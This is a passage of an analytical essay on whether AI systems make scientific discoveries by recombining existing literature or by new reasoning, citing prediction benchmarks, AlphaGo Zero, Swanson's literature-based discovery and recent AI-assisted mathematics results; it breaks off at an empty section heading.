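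Abreu and colleagues found that combining facts from different fields was much harder for models than averaging or choosing. Their model knew nearly all the individual facts and had seen 80,000 examples of two-step questions within single fields. Yet it answered only 34% of two-step questions that crossed fields, compared with 20% for a crude guessing method. Rewording the training text in varied ways raised this to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step before answering, it got more than 60% right, so it evidently needed a little explicit reasoning to combine the facts it knew. The model was small by current standards, though a larger one had done little better in preliminary tests.

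Broad competence does not automatically fill a specific gap, but it can greatly reduce the training needed to start filling it. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a chess model that was never trained to predict a reply to check. When in check, it gave about 48% of its probability to moves that ignored the threat, against 2% for a model with ordinary training. When the researchers added replies to check back into its training, it shifted a third of its probability away from those moves after less than 1% of the training text it would have needed from scratch.

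### Predicting experiments that nobody has run

Predicting unpublished experimental results is a good test of whether a model can outperform the people it learned from, because it cannot copy the answer. Like a specialist, it has to work from related findings.

The best-known early success is on BrainBench, a test from *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024). Neuroscientists and models each saw two versions of a recent abstract, one real and one with altered results, and had to pick the real one. The models did better than the neuroscientists, and were right more often when they were more confident. They may not have used anything like human reasoning, since *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text written backwards also did very well. These results fit the knowledge-use account quite well, because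 they suggest that absorbing enough patterns from the literature can beat expert judgement on some questions.

Models do less well on harder tests. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used 405 questions from recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models got between 14% and 26% right, while human experts got about 20%. But the experts were much better at judging which outcomes they could predict. They were right about 80% of the time on outcomes they considered most predictable and 5% on those they considered least predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they considered an outcome, so a laboratory that wants to skip experiments with obvious results would do better to ask the experts.

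Sehwag and colleagues also gave the models background knowledge that specialists had selected, which raised accuracy by about three percentage points. When the models supplied their own background knowledge, accuracy often fell. The models were trained on an enormous amount of science but were poor at identifying which parts mattered, a serious weakness in systems whose main advantage is supposed to be their use of knowledge.

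Models have done better at predicting the results of AI research. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that picks which of two research ideas will work better. It got 64.4% of questions about language processing right, beating 25 human experts by a large margin. But its developers had trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas with known results. On the full set of questions, the system scored 77%, while o3, a leading model of the time without that training, did no better than guessing, even with the same access to papers.

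*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how well AI models and 24 experienced researchers chose a series of machine-learning experiments and learned from the results. The same AI programmer carried out everyone's experiments so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Jaffe and Sherburn used only eight tasks and chose ones with quick feedback and easily checked results, but many important research questions have neither.

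The newest studies lack a human comparison, so they cannot show whether models beat specialists. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) found that in 82% of cases Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt, and that its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in results. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had models rank laboratory experiments by outcome, such as the yield of a reaction. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random, the best model scored 0.478 on the public tasks. Twelve of the thirteen systems also beat chance on unpublished experiments, which they could not have looked up.

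The models' rankings in this last study agreed with one another more (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). The models tended to rely on the same simple rules of thumb, so a vote among them would remove fewer mistakes than a vote among as many independent models. GPT-6 Astra also showed no detectable gain from more thinking, though it took almost five times as long at its highest effort setting as at its medium one.

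*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that people were better than GPT-4o at forecasting advances in AI. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so this result is weak evidence about current models. Models can beat specialists at some kinds of prediction, but wide reading does not give them a reliable advantage at prediction in general.

### Learning from results instead of people

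*What Broke & Why* distinguishes what people can demonstrate from what they can only judge. Imitation can teach only what they can demonstrate. A chess player cannot demonstrate better moves than she can find, but she can easily see who won. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a score and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well, so it can improve even when nobody could have shown it how.

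Go is the clearest historical case. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), used no human games and started with only the rules and random moves. For each position, a neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who would win, and a search used these suggestions to look ahead. The search usually found better moves than the network had suggested, so DeepMind trained the network to suggest those moves and to predict the winner more accurately. The improved network then guided a better search, and the cycle repeated.

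After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee. It had rediscovered standard sequences that people had developed over centuries, and later came to prefer some new ones. A similar network that DeepMind trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves but played worse. AlphaZero then applied AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. Using thousands of specialised processors, it overtook the strongest existing programs in both within hours.

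Games are unusually easy to learn from in this way because the rules are exact, the result is clear and a program can easily play another game. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think the approach can go much further. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that the strongest systems will soon have little left to learn from human data, which cannot contain discoveries beyond current human understanding. They want AI agents to learn over long periods from the consequences of their own actions, with rewards based on measurements in the world. For example, an agent that helps someone get fit might learn from the person's heart rate and sleep.

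*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports a small case of learning from results. Giving a model records of earlier experiments in the same setting improved its ranking of new experiments in all five settings, by an average of 0.27 on the same kind of scale that Tu and colleagues used. The records gave the model information it had not learned from general text.

Developers widely use reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. They give a language model a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a programming task with tests, let it make many attempts, and reinforce the ones that succeed. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that this training had raised a model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition from about 16% to more than 70%. The model was not shown any worked solutions during that stage.

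### Better use of knowledge or added ability

Such gains may only mean that the model has become more reliable at solving problems it could already solve. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 70%, its test score rises sharply. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found this pattern in several models. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the original versions solved more problems when given many attempts. Later that year, researchers at Nvidia reported that much longer training enabled a model to solve some puzzles that the original version never solved, even in many attempts.

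Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability. Suppose a proof needs 50 steps, all of a familiar kind. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete about one proof in 200. If it improves to 99% per step, it will complete about three in five, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

Under the earlier definition of raw intelligence, a model gains ability when it devises new methods. If it applies human methods more reliably, it has mostly made better use of human knowledge. Training on mathematics and code probably does some of both, and test scores alone are not enough to determine how much of each.

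AlphaGo Zero's success plainly did not come from better use of human knowledge, but it did not come from reasoning alone either. On DeepMind's rating scale, the full program scored 5,185 and the network without the search scored 3,055, well below the 3,739 of the version that beat Lee. So the program needed both the judgement stored in its network and a great deal of fast calculation. It had built up that judgement over millions of games, using what it learned from earlier games in later ones, much as a human culture builds up know-how over generations.

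Professional Go players have since had years to study the games of such programs. They play better than their predecessors did, but the programs still beat them easily. Giving people everything the machine knows would decide between the two accounts, and this is a rough version of that experiment. The programs kept their lead, which counts against the idea that human knowledge is enough. However, much of what the network learned is in a form that people cannot use, and it also calculates far faster than they do, so the result doesn't show how much of the remaining gap is due to raw intelligence.

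### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues discuss a reason to think present systems will not get far beyond human concepts, which their co-author Alexander Lerchner calls the abstraction barrier. Science needs basic concepts such as force, which people had to extract from observations of the physical world. Language models receive these concepts ready-made, as words and symbols. Lerchner argues that computation alone cannot discover new ones, because something that has experiences must first connect physical reality to the symbols.

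The report illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton. The model seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Silver and Sutton similarly suggest that a system trained on human thought from several thousand years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits.

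The thought experiment is less damaging than it seems, because no scholar of that period could have derived general relativity from the existing books either. In the more than two centuries between Newton's theory of gravity and Einstein's, physicists developed new mathematics and made observations that Newton's theory could not explain. A fairer test would let the model make observations, or ask only whether it could derive Newton's theory from the work of Galileo and Kepler.

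AlphaGo Zero is a partial reply to Lerchner's argument, since it found useful patterns that nobody had given it. But people had already reduced Go to a grid, two colours of stone and a set of rules, and his argument concerns the earlier step of finding the right symbols for an unfamiliar part of the world. Success at board games cannot settle the philosophical question of whether that step requires experience in his sense, or only sensors and a way to test predictions.

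If the barrier is real, it weakens the raw-intelligence account more than the knowledge-use account. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a single system might then reason at near-human level and get its superhuman results from speed and memory, while large groups of such systems could still become superintelligent. They also think that reinforcement learning and direct interaction with the world might overcome the barrier. But a system that forms new concepts has to test them, and faster thinking does not speed up chemical reactions or living cells, so the pace of experiments could limit progress in chemistry and biology. This limit mostly does not apply to pure mathematics, because a computer can check a proof without a laboratory experiment.

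## How discoveries come from connecting existing knowledge

Experiments are slow, but scientists have already run millions of them, and nobody has read more than a tiny share of the results. If two published findings together imply a third that nobody has noticed, someone who reads both may make a discovery, or at least learn which experiment to run next. Making a new idea by joining existing ones, often from separate fields, is called recombination. The knowledge-use account depends heavily on it, because if the culture overhang held only answers that somebody already had, using it would mostly save people time.

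### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called these unnoticed connections "undiscovered public knowledge". His first example, in 1986, concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. A few papers reported that Raynaud's patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells, which have to bend to get through narrow vessels. Papers on diet reported that fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. According to *EpiphaNet*, the titles of the fish-oil papers did not mention Raynaud's. Swanson connected the two sets of findings and proposed that fish oil might help.

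The general pattern is that one literature links A to B, another links B to C, and nobody has asked whether A and C are connected. The two links are a reason to look for a connection, but they don't prove that one exists. Fish oil might thin the blood too little to help with Raynaud's, or thick blood might be a result of Raynaud's and not a cause.

DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, gave 32 patients capsules of fish oil or olive oil and timed how long cold took to stop the blood flow in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31 to 47 minutes after six weeks. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit. Among those with primary Raynaud's, the kind without an underlying disease, the researchers could no longer induce an attack at a later visit in five of the 11 who took fish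 oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. The researchers reported a p-value of 0.05 for this difference, but Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small numbers, gives about a 12% chance of a gap at least that favourable to fish oil if the oil had no effect.

A later review, *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009), covered 20 trials of treatments for Raynaud's, including three on essential fatty acids, the family that includes the active ingredients of fish oil. It found no significant benefit from any of the nutritional supplements, although most of the trials were old and of poor quality. Swanson's idea was sensible but still has only weak support, though people often describe it as a discovery that medicine later confirmed. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?*, for example, lists it among hypotheses that clinical trials validated.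 Swanson's other well-known link, between magnesium and migraine, seems to have stronger support. Elicit's *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* (2025), an overview by a company that makes an AI tool for searching papers, reports that trials supported it.

### Why specialists miss connections

Swanson blamed specialisation for these gaps. Benjamin Jones's *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008) explains why specialisation keeps increasing. Everyone is born knowing nothing and learns at a limited rate. As knowledge grows, new researchers must either study longer before reaching the frontier or aim for a narrower part of it. Jones calls this the burden of knowledge.

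Jones found signs of both responses in about two million American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average age at first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade, and the average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Each decade, solo inventors became about 6% less likely to switch fields between patents. The age trend is the least certain of these findings because Jones could find birth dates for only some inventors, who were not a random sample. But according to History News Network's *Science discoveries getting rarer, made by older researchers*, the average age at which people did their Nobel-winning work also rose, by 5.83 years during the twentieth century.

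Jones found, surprisingly, that people start inventing at about the same age however much there is to learn in their field. The average age at first patent was about 29 for both furniture and X-ray equipment. But people in fields with more to learn specialise more and work in bigger teams. Drug patents had an average of 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement device patents. Jones suggests that people avoid careers that require much more training than others for the same reward, so they train for about as long in every field and learn a smaller share of what is known in fields with more to learn.

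Teams can combine knowledge that is divided among specialists, but only if somebody knows which expert is missing. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out the architecture of the first microprocessor but did not know how to turn it into a working chip. According to an account Jones quotes, perhaps one person in the world knew how, and they were lucky enough to get him. By contrast, nobody studying Raynaud's in 1985 had any reason to recruit an expert on fish oil.

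An AI system that has read everything escapes much of this burden. Its developers train it once, and each copy then starts with some knowledge of every field. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Jones suggests that bringing together wide-ranging knowledge may be AI's essential advantage in research. It is harder to say how much progress this would bring, because wide reading would not fix a shortage of easy discoveries. In Jones's earlier model, such a shortage slows economic growth in much the same way as the burden of knowledge, so researchers cannot tell the two apart from growth figures alone.

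Reading two papers also doesn't guarantee connecting them. The small model that Abreu and colleagues trained was much better at learning facts than at connecting them.

### More combinations than anyone can check

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman based a theory of economic growth on combining existing ideas. He compared new ideas to new plant varieties, which breeders make by crossing old ones. The number of possible crosses grows much faster than the number of varieties. A set of 1,000 findings contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. If one pair in a thousand leads to a useful new finding, the first round produces about 500. Pairing these with each other and with the old ones produces about 625 more, and the round after that produces about 1,130.

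If this continued, knowledge would grow explosively, but somebody has to turn each promising pair into something that works. In Weitzman's model, the number of new ideas in a round is

H × π(J/H)

where H is the number of untried pairs, J is the amount of resources available for developing them, and π is the chance that a pair succeeds, given its share of those resources. While pairs are scarce, having more of them helps. Eventually there are so many that each gets a tiny share, and its chance of success falls in proportion. The total then depends on J alone, and ten times as many pairs would produce no more ideas. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited by our ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones, since we will never run short of possible ideas.

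AI could increase J enormously if developing an idea mostly means reading and thinking. If judging one combination takes an hour, one person would need about 83,000 working years to judge the 166 million triples from 1,000 findings. The system imagined earlier, with 10,000 copies that each think ten times as fast as a person, would need about ten weeks. But scientific literature contains far more than 1,000 findings. PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, grows by more than a million papers a year, according to *A Computational Inflection for Scientific Discovery*. A million papers make about 500 billion pairs, which would take the same system about 570 years to judge.

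Checking more combinations also brings diminishing returns. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles I. Jones studies how recombination could produce steady economic growth. The gains depend on how the values of combinations are distributed. If most are nearly worthless and good ones get exponentially rarer as the standard rises, the average value of the best among K combinations is proportional to ln K + 0.577, as in Henrich's model of Tasmania. Checking all the triples of 1,000 findings instead of all the pairs would then mean checking 333 times as many combinations, but the best one would be only about 42% better on average.

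So a good deal depends on knowing where to look, and early attempts to automate Swanson's method were bad at this. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked concepts indirectly connected to Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th when ranked by the number of shared links and 1,512th when ranked by a statistical measure of their strength. Magnesium did better for migraine, at 166th and 458th. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* raised fish oil from 141st to as high as 45th by filtering out irrelevant links, but its developers already knew the answer they were looking for. Swanson had an advantage over these programs because he suffered from both Raynaud's and migraines, so he knew which questions he cared about and what the symptoms were like.

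A modern language model can judge a combination much more intelligently than a program that counts links, but it needs to be extremely accurate. Suppose 50 of the 499,500 pairs are worth pursuing and the model judges 99% of pairs correctly. It will find nearly all of the 50, but it will also approve about 5,000 useless pairs, so only about 1% of the pairs it approves will be worth pursuing. At 99.99% accuracy, about half will be.

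Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, expected AI to speed up growth mainly by predicting which combinations of existing knowledge have the most potential. Their later paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2024), adds that the gains may depend on heavy investment in testing, since someone has to try out what the AI recommends. Better judgement reduces the amount of testing needed, but picking the one good idea out of thousands of plausible ones is a large part of what people mean by scientific brilliance. Recombination therefore supports the knowledge-use account less clearly than it first appears to.

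### Early machine searches

In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues tested how much a very simple program could extract from the literature on materials. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* describes how they used 3.3 million abstracts to give each word a list of 200 numbers, so that words that appear in similar contexts have similar numbers. They then ranked materials by how similar the numbers for their chemical formulas were to those for the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. Some materials near the top had probably never been described in print as thermoelectrics.

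To test whether such a ranking could have predicted later research, the team made new rankings using only the abstracts available in each earlier year. On average, a material in the top 50 was eight times as likely as a randomly chosen one to be studied as a thermoelectric within five years. It was three times as likely when compared only with materials that had a suitable electronic structure. Three of the top five from 2009 later gave good results in the laboratory. Most of this evidence concerns what scientists chose to study, though, and they tend to choose materials that resemble the ones they know, so the program may have predicted their habits as well as the properties of the materials.

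The best medical example came a year later, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when the company BenevolentAI searched for an existing drug that might treat the disease. It used relationships that its software had extracted from papers, along with other machine-learning methods. According to Elicit, it narrowed 378 candidates to six within two days, then chose baricitinib, a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis. In a clinical trial, patients who took baricitinib recovered faster and fewer of them died, and American regulators authorised it for emergency use that November. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for fish oil. But researchers have worked on such methods for more than three decades, and Elicit could find few other cases that led to a trial or an approved drug.

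By 2024, language models could read the papers themselves. FutureHouse, a research non-profit in San Francisco, built a system called PaperQA2 that searches for papers, collects relevant passages and writes an answer with citations. It correctly answered 66% of a set of difficult questions about recent biology papers, compared with 68% for biologists. Counting only the questions each answered, PaperQA2 was right 85% of the time and the biologists 74%. FutureHouse also used it to look for claims in biology papers that other papers contradict. It reported a little over two per paper, and experts agreed with about 70% of them. Hardly anybody checks papers this way systematically, because it would take a person far too long. Still, finding an answer or a contradiction is easier than proposing a hypothesis worth testing.

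### Google's AI co-scientist

Google designed its AI co-scientist, which runs on its Gemini models, to propose hypotheses. It announced the system in February 2025 and formally published the work in 2026. After a scientist describes a research goal, some AI agents search the literature and suggest hypotheses, and others criticise them. Much of the system's work is choosing among these ideas through a tournament in which hypotheses compete in pairs. Agents revise or combine the winners before the next round.

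The co-scientist's best-known test concerned pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria. These pieces build their own protein shells, but to get into a new cell they need a tail, which they take from a virus that infects bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how the same pieces of DNA reached so many species. After years of work, they had shown that the shells can pick up tails from many kinds of virus, and that each kind of tail fits different bacteria. They had not published this when they asked the co-scientist the question. It gave five hypotheses and ranked the correct one first.

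*New Scientist* soon reported that much of the answer had already been published. Penadés's team had written a 2023 paper about how this DNA steals viral tails, and the co-scientist had been given that paper. The missing step was that shells could pick up loose tails outside the cell in which they formed. The researchers had at first assumed that the tails had to come from viruses infecting the same cell, and the AI may have succeeded partly because it did not make this assumption. Penadés agreed that the pieces were public, but said they were scattered and the system had put them together. In another of Google's examples, the system had suggested drugs to treat scarring of the liver, but Steven O'Reilly, a scientist at the biotech company Alcyomics, told the magazine that all of them were already well known to reduce scarring.

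The bacterial case is good evidence for recombination. The fact that its ingredients were in print hardly counts against it, since all of Swanson's were too. It is weaker evidence that AI could do this kind of research alone, because Penadés's team chose a question they knew had an interesting answer and supplied the most relevant paper. We also cannot infer from a single success how often the top-ranked hypothesis is wrong, which matters a great deal when each one might take a laboratory years to test.

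### Solutions to Erdős problems that were already published

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Many readers took this to mean that the model had proved them. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists the problems, called the announcement a dramatic misrepresentation, and Weil deleted the post. Bloom explained that "open" on his site means only that he does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers in which mathematicians had already solved the ten problems.

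The actual result was still impressive. Two mathematicians, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, sent the model thousands of queries and checked what it found. Erdős problems are famous, and people who care about them regularly visit the public website that lists them, yet ten published solutions had gone unnoticed. An ordinary search can easily miss a paper containing a solution if its author used different terms or never mentioned Erdős. If unused knowledge is this easy to find in a small, unusually well-organised part of mathematics, there is probably a lot more of it in larger, messier fields.

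These finds are unusually valuable in mathematics because a reader can check an old proof and then rely on it. A forgotten medical paper may be wrong, and someone has to repeat the experiment to find out. Each of the ten solutions was already complete in one place, so none required combining knowledge from different sources. They support the claim that people use published knowledge badly, but the new proofs that AI systems later produced are a better test of whether AI can add to it.

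### Whether breakthroughs come from combining ideas

A system that was perfect at combining existing ideas might still not produce the most important discoveries. Li, Lin and Wu (2024), in *Can Generative AI Generate Breakthrough Ideas?*, argue that breakthroughs happen when a new idea does the same job better than an old one. The light bulb replaced the candle, and nobody would have invented it by combining candles with something else. A television built into a microwave oven would be a new combination, and might be useful, but it would replace neither televisions nor microwaves.

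Researchers measured how far apart the fields of each article's references were, and how disruptive the article was, for nearly 35 million journal articles from 1900 to 2010. An article counts as disruptive if later authors who cite it tend not to cite its sources, which suggests that it has superseded them. Articles that drew on more distant fields were less disruptive in every discipline and period they examined. The researchers also compared early and later versions of 3,382 papers and found that papers became less disruptive when their authors broadened them.

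The measure may be unfair to broad papers, however. A paper that draws on several fields often has more references, so anyone who cites it is more likely to cite one of its sources too, however original it is. Comparing versions of the same paper does not solve this, since authors who broaden a paper usually add references. A paper can also be valuable without being disruptive. If fish oil had turned out to be an excellent treatment for Raynaud's, it would have helped patients, but research on blood viscosity would have carried on as before. In an earlier study of almost 18 million papers, published in 2013, Brian Uzzi and colleagues measured citations instead. Papers that added a few unusual combinations to a mostly conventional set of references were about twice as likely as others to be highly cited.

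Some breakthroughs both combine ideas and replace them. Li and colleagues use Einstein's theory of gravity as an example of competition, because it displaced Newton's. But Einstein built it with a geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann had developed in the 1850s for other reasons. Einstein added the physical idea that let him identify which mathematics he needed. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that AI could produce many breakthroughs by joining distant fields at random, but much less reason to doubt that it could do so by starting from an important problem and searching all existing knowledge for what it needs to solve it.

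There is a related worry that AI can fill gaps in knowledge but cannot extend it. Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, gives the example of a drug whose effects are known at 10mg and 50mg. An AI can reliably predict the effect of 30mg, but not of 100mg. His model places questions along a line and lets the answers drift randomly from one to the next. Between two known answers that are a distance X apart, the uncertainty (measured as variance) at a distance d from one of them is

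d(X − d)/X

which is never more than X/4, however the answers drift. Beyond the last known answer, it keeps growing with distance. Gans assumes that AI works only between known answers. Scientists in his model then respond to a moderately capable AI by choosing less ambitious questions, so that their results stay close enough together for the AI to fill the gaps. Once the AI can bridge wider gaps, they become more ambitious than they were without it.

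Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) find a different conflict in their model of competing firms. AI makes it easier for both a firm and its rivals to draw on distant fields, so each radical invention earns profits for a shorter time before another replaces it. These are models of incentives, not evidence about what AI can do. If AI systems ran whole research programmes themselves, the career and profit motives in the models might matter much less.

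### Why businesses that mined papers failed

Companies have mostly not got rich by finding discoveries in the existing literature, although one would expect them to if valuable ones were waiting there. In *The Business of Extracting Knowledge from Academic Publications*, the programmer Markus Strasser describes spending months building tools to search biomedical papers. One could find every study that had increased the yield of a certain yeast by at least 250%. Young researchers told him that the tools would have saved them months of work, but companies that could have paid for them were only moderately interested. A technical director at the Allen Institute for AI, which runs a search engine used by millions of researchers, told him that the institute was also struggling to find significant demand.

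Strasser concluded that finding relevant papers is a tiny part of research and development. Established experts already know their field and whom to ask about it. Papers are often unreliable, and some leave out what a competitor would most like to know. A chemist who has made a new molecule may describe the method as briefly as reviewers will allow, to keep a head start on the next one. Much of the skill involved is not written down. When DuPont bought the patent for making artificial silk, it could not get the process to work until it brought in the original inventors.

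In Jones's 2025 model, a laboratory might gain little from an AI that studies the literature. In the model's strictest version, every research task is essential, and doing more of one cannot make up for doing less of another. If a laboratory spends a tenth of its budget on studying the literature and an AI then does that work for free, the laboratory can spend the money on its other tasks and progress 1/0.9 times as fast, or about 11% faster.

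Strasser's experience is fairly weak evidence about current AI. He was working in 2020 and 2021, when, by his own account, software could not reliably check a claim against the literature, let alone reason about it. Sales also measure what customers will pay for, and a specialist is unlikely to pay for ideas from fields she does not know she needs. The 11% figure also holds only if the laboratory keeps doing the same projects. If a forgotten paper showed that the laboratory was about to spend five years on the wrong protein, it would save far more than the time spent reading it.

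## Whether AI's discoveries in mathematics and cryptography used known ideas or new ones

Mathematics avoids most of the obstacles that Strasser met in biomedicine, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a proof. If AI systems can turn existing knowledge into discoveries, or go beyond it, this should happen first in mathematics. Between May and November 2026, AI settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so the evidence is now far better than it was a year earlier.

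### What people expected

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thought that current systems were unlikely to make the discoveries that some leading laboratories hoped for (Nolan, 2025, *AI is more likely to create a generation of ‘yes-men on servers’*). He thought breakthroughs would need AI that questioned its training data, took counterintuitive approaches and asked unexpected questions, according to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Creating New Knowledge, Hugging Face Co-Founder Says*. Others, including the statistician Nikita Zhivotovskiy, expected models mainly to recombine existing results.

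The evidence from early 2026 did not contradict them. In February, mathematicians gave AI models ten research-level questions that were unlikely to have appeared in their training data, in a challenge called First Proof. The models solved more than half within a week, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). But the mathematicians already knew the answers, so a model could do well without going beyond what people could do. The same is true of the olympiad-level problems on which Google DeepMind's system Aletheia scored 95.1% in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026).

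Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Nature that he would have expected AI systems to be making big discoveries already, because they had superhuman knowledge of existing mathematics, reasoned well and never got tired or demotivated. People who hold the knowledge-use account had even more reason to be surprised that this hadn't happened, because they think almost exactly that combination should be enough.

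### A geometry problem solved with number theory

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For nearly 80 years, the best known arrangements were based on square grids, and most mathematicians agreed with Erdős that no arrangement could do much better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this.

Grids do so well because a point can have many neighbours at the same distance. In the grid of all points with whole-number coordinates, (0, 0) has eight neighbours at a distance of √5, such as (1, 2) and (−2, 1), because 5 = 1² + 2². It has 16 neighbours at √65 and 32 at √1105, and we can shrink the grid to make any one of these distances equal to 1.

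These distances work well because of how their squares factor. The squared distance 1105, for example, is 5 × 13 × 17. If we allow i, the square root of −1, then 5 splits further into (2 + i)(2 − i), and 13 and 17 split in the same way. Each such prime gives a choice between two factors, which doubles the number of steps of the right length. But each new prime is larger than the last, so the grid has to be bigger to fit the steps, and the number of neighbours per point therefore grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, even n^0.001.

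The model's construction uses the same few small primes in a larger number system, which includes other irrational numbers. In that system, one small prime can split into many pairs of factors, and each pair adds another choice. The elements of the system form a grid in many dimensions. The construction flattens part of this grid onto the plane so that the chosen steps are exactly one unit long.

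Higher dimensions require more points, so the gain depends on how fast the number of neighbours per point grows relative to the number of points. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra dimension multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the number of neighbours per point by 1.1. Then neighbours per point grow as n to the power ln 1.1/ln 1000, which is about 0.014. The actual construction achieves a similar rate, giving more than n^1.014 pairs according to *OpenAI Disproves the Unit Distance Conjecture*. The gain matters only for enormous sets, because n^0.014 does not reach 2 until n is about 3 × 10²¹.

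This requires an endless supply of larger number systems in which the same small primes keep splitting and the elements don't become too thinly spread. Number theorists already had the tools to show that these exist. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in 1964 that suitable towers of number systems can go on forever, and others later learned to control how primes behave in them. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues, presents a short version of the proof and traces its crucial ideas to this earlier work.

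The new step was to apply these towers to a question about points in a plane and use them to disprove the conjecture. Scientific American reported that experts had tried harder to prove Erdős right than to find a counterexample, and that even those looking for one would probably not have followed such a tedious path without some hint of success. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine mathematicians, told the magazine that AIs can try all the known methods and "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" without getting overwhelmed. Litt called the disproof the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

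OpenAI supplied the question while testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Model Disproves Unit Distance Problem, Overturning 80-Year Assumption*. But nobody had to tell the model which field to draw on, whereas Penadés's team had partly done so for Google's co-scientist by giving it their most relevant paper. The result is therefore the best case so far for the knowledge-use account. The ideas it required had been in print for years, in a literature that few people who study points in the plane would know well. The model's knowledge was broad enough to include that literature, and it kept working on the problem until it could make those ideas work.

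### A counterexample without an explanation

The next famous result, on the Jacobian conjecture, is harder to classify. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. With one number, if the slope of the polynomial is the same everywhere and is not zero, its graph is a straight line, so we can always work back from the output to the input. With several numbers, the Jacobian determinant replaces the slope. If it is constant and not zero, we can undo the map within any small enough region. The conjecture is that we can then undo the whole map.

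This is false without the restriction to polynomials. The exponential function e^z can be undone near every point, but it equals 1 at both 0 and 2πi, so the output alone does not determine the input. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the model Claude Fable 5 to find three polynomials in three variables that can also be undone near every point but give the same output for different inputs. Cook (2026) summed up the result in the title *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*. When Cook asked Claude about it a couple of days later, Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample, which suggests the answer was not in its training data.

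In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the example is extremely quick to check but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. Three general polynomials of degree six in three variables have 252 coefficients in total. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹²⁰ combinations to try. So the model, or Alpöge and the model together, must have narrowed the search with some understanding of what a counterexample would look like.

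It is less clear what that understanding was. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen found simple properties that explain which combinations of variables appear in the polynomials, but they could not explain the coefficients. A counterexample can settle a question without giving anyone an idea they can use again. People also had some part in finding this one, since Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question, as Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) note in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

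### Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis

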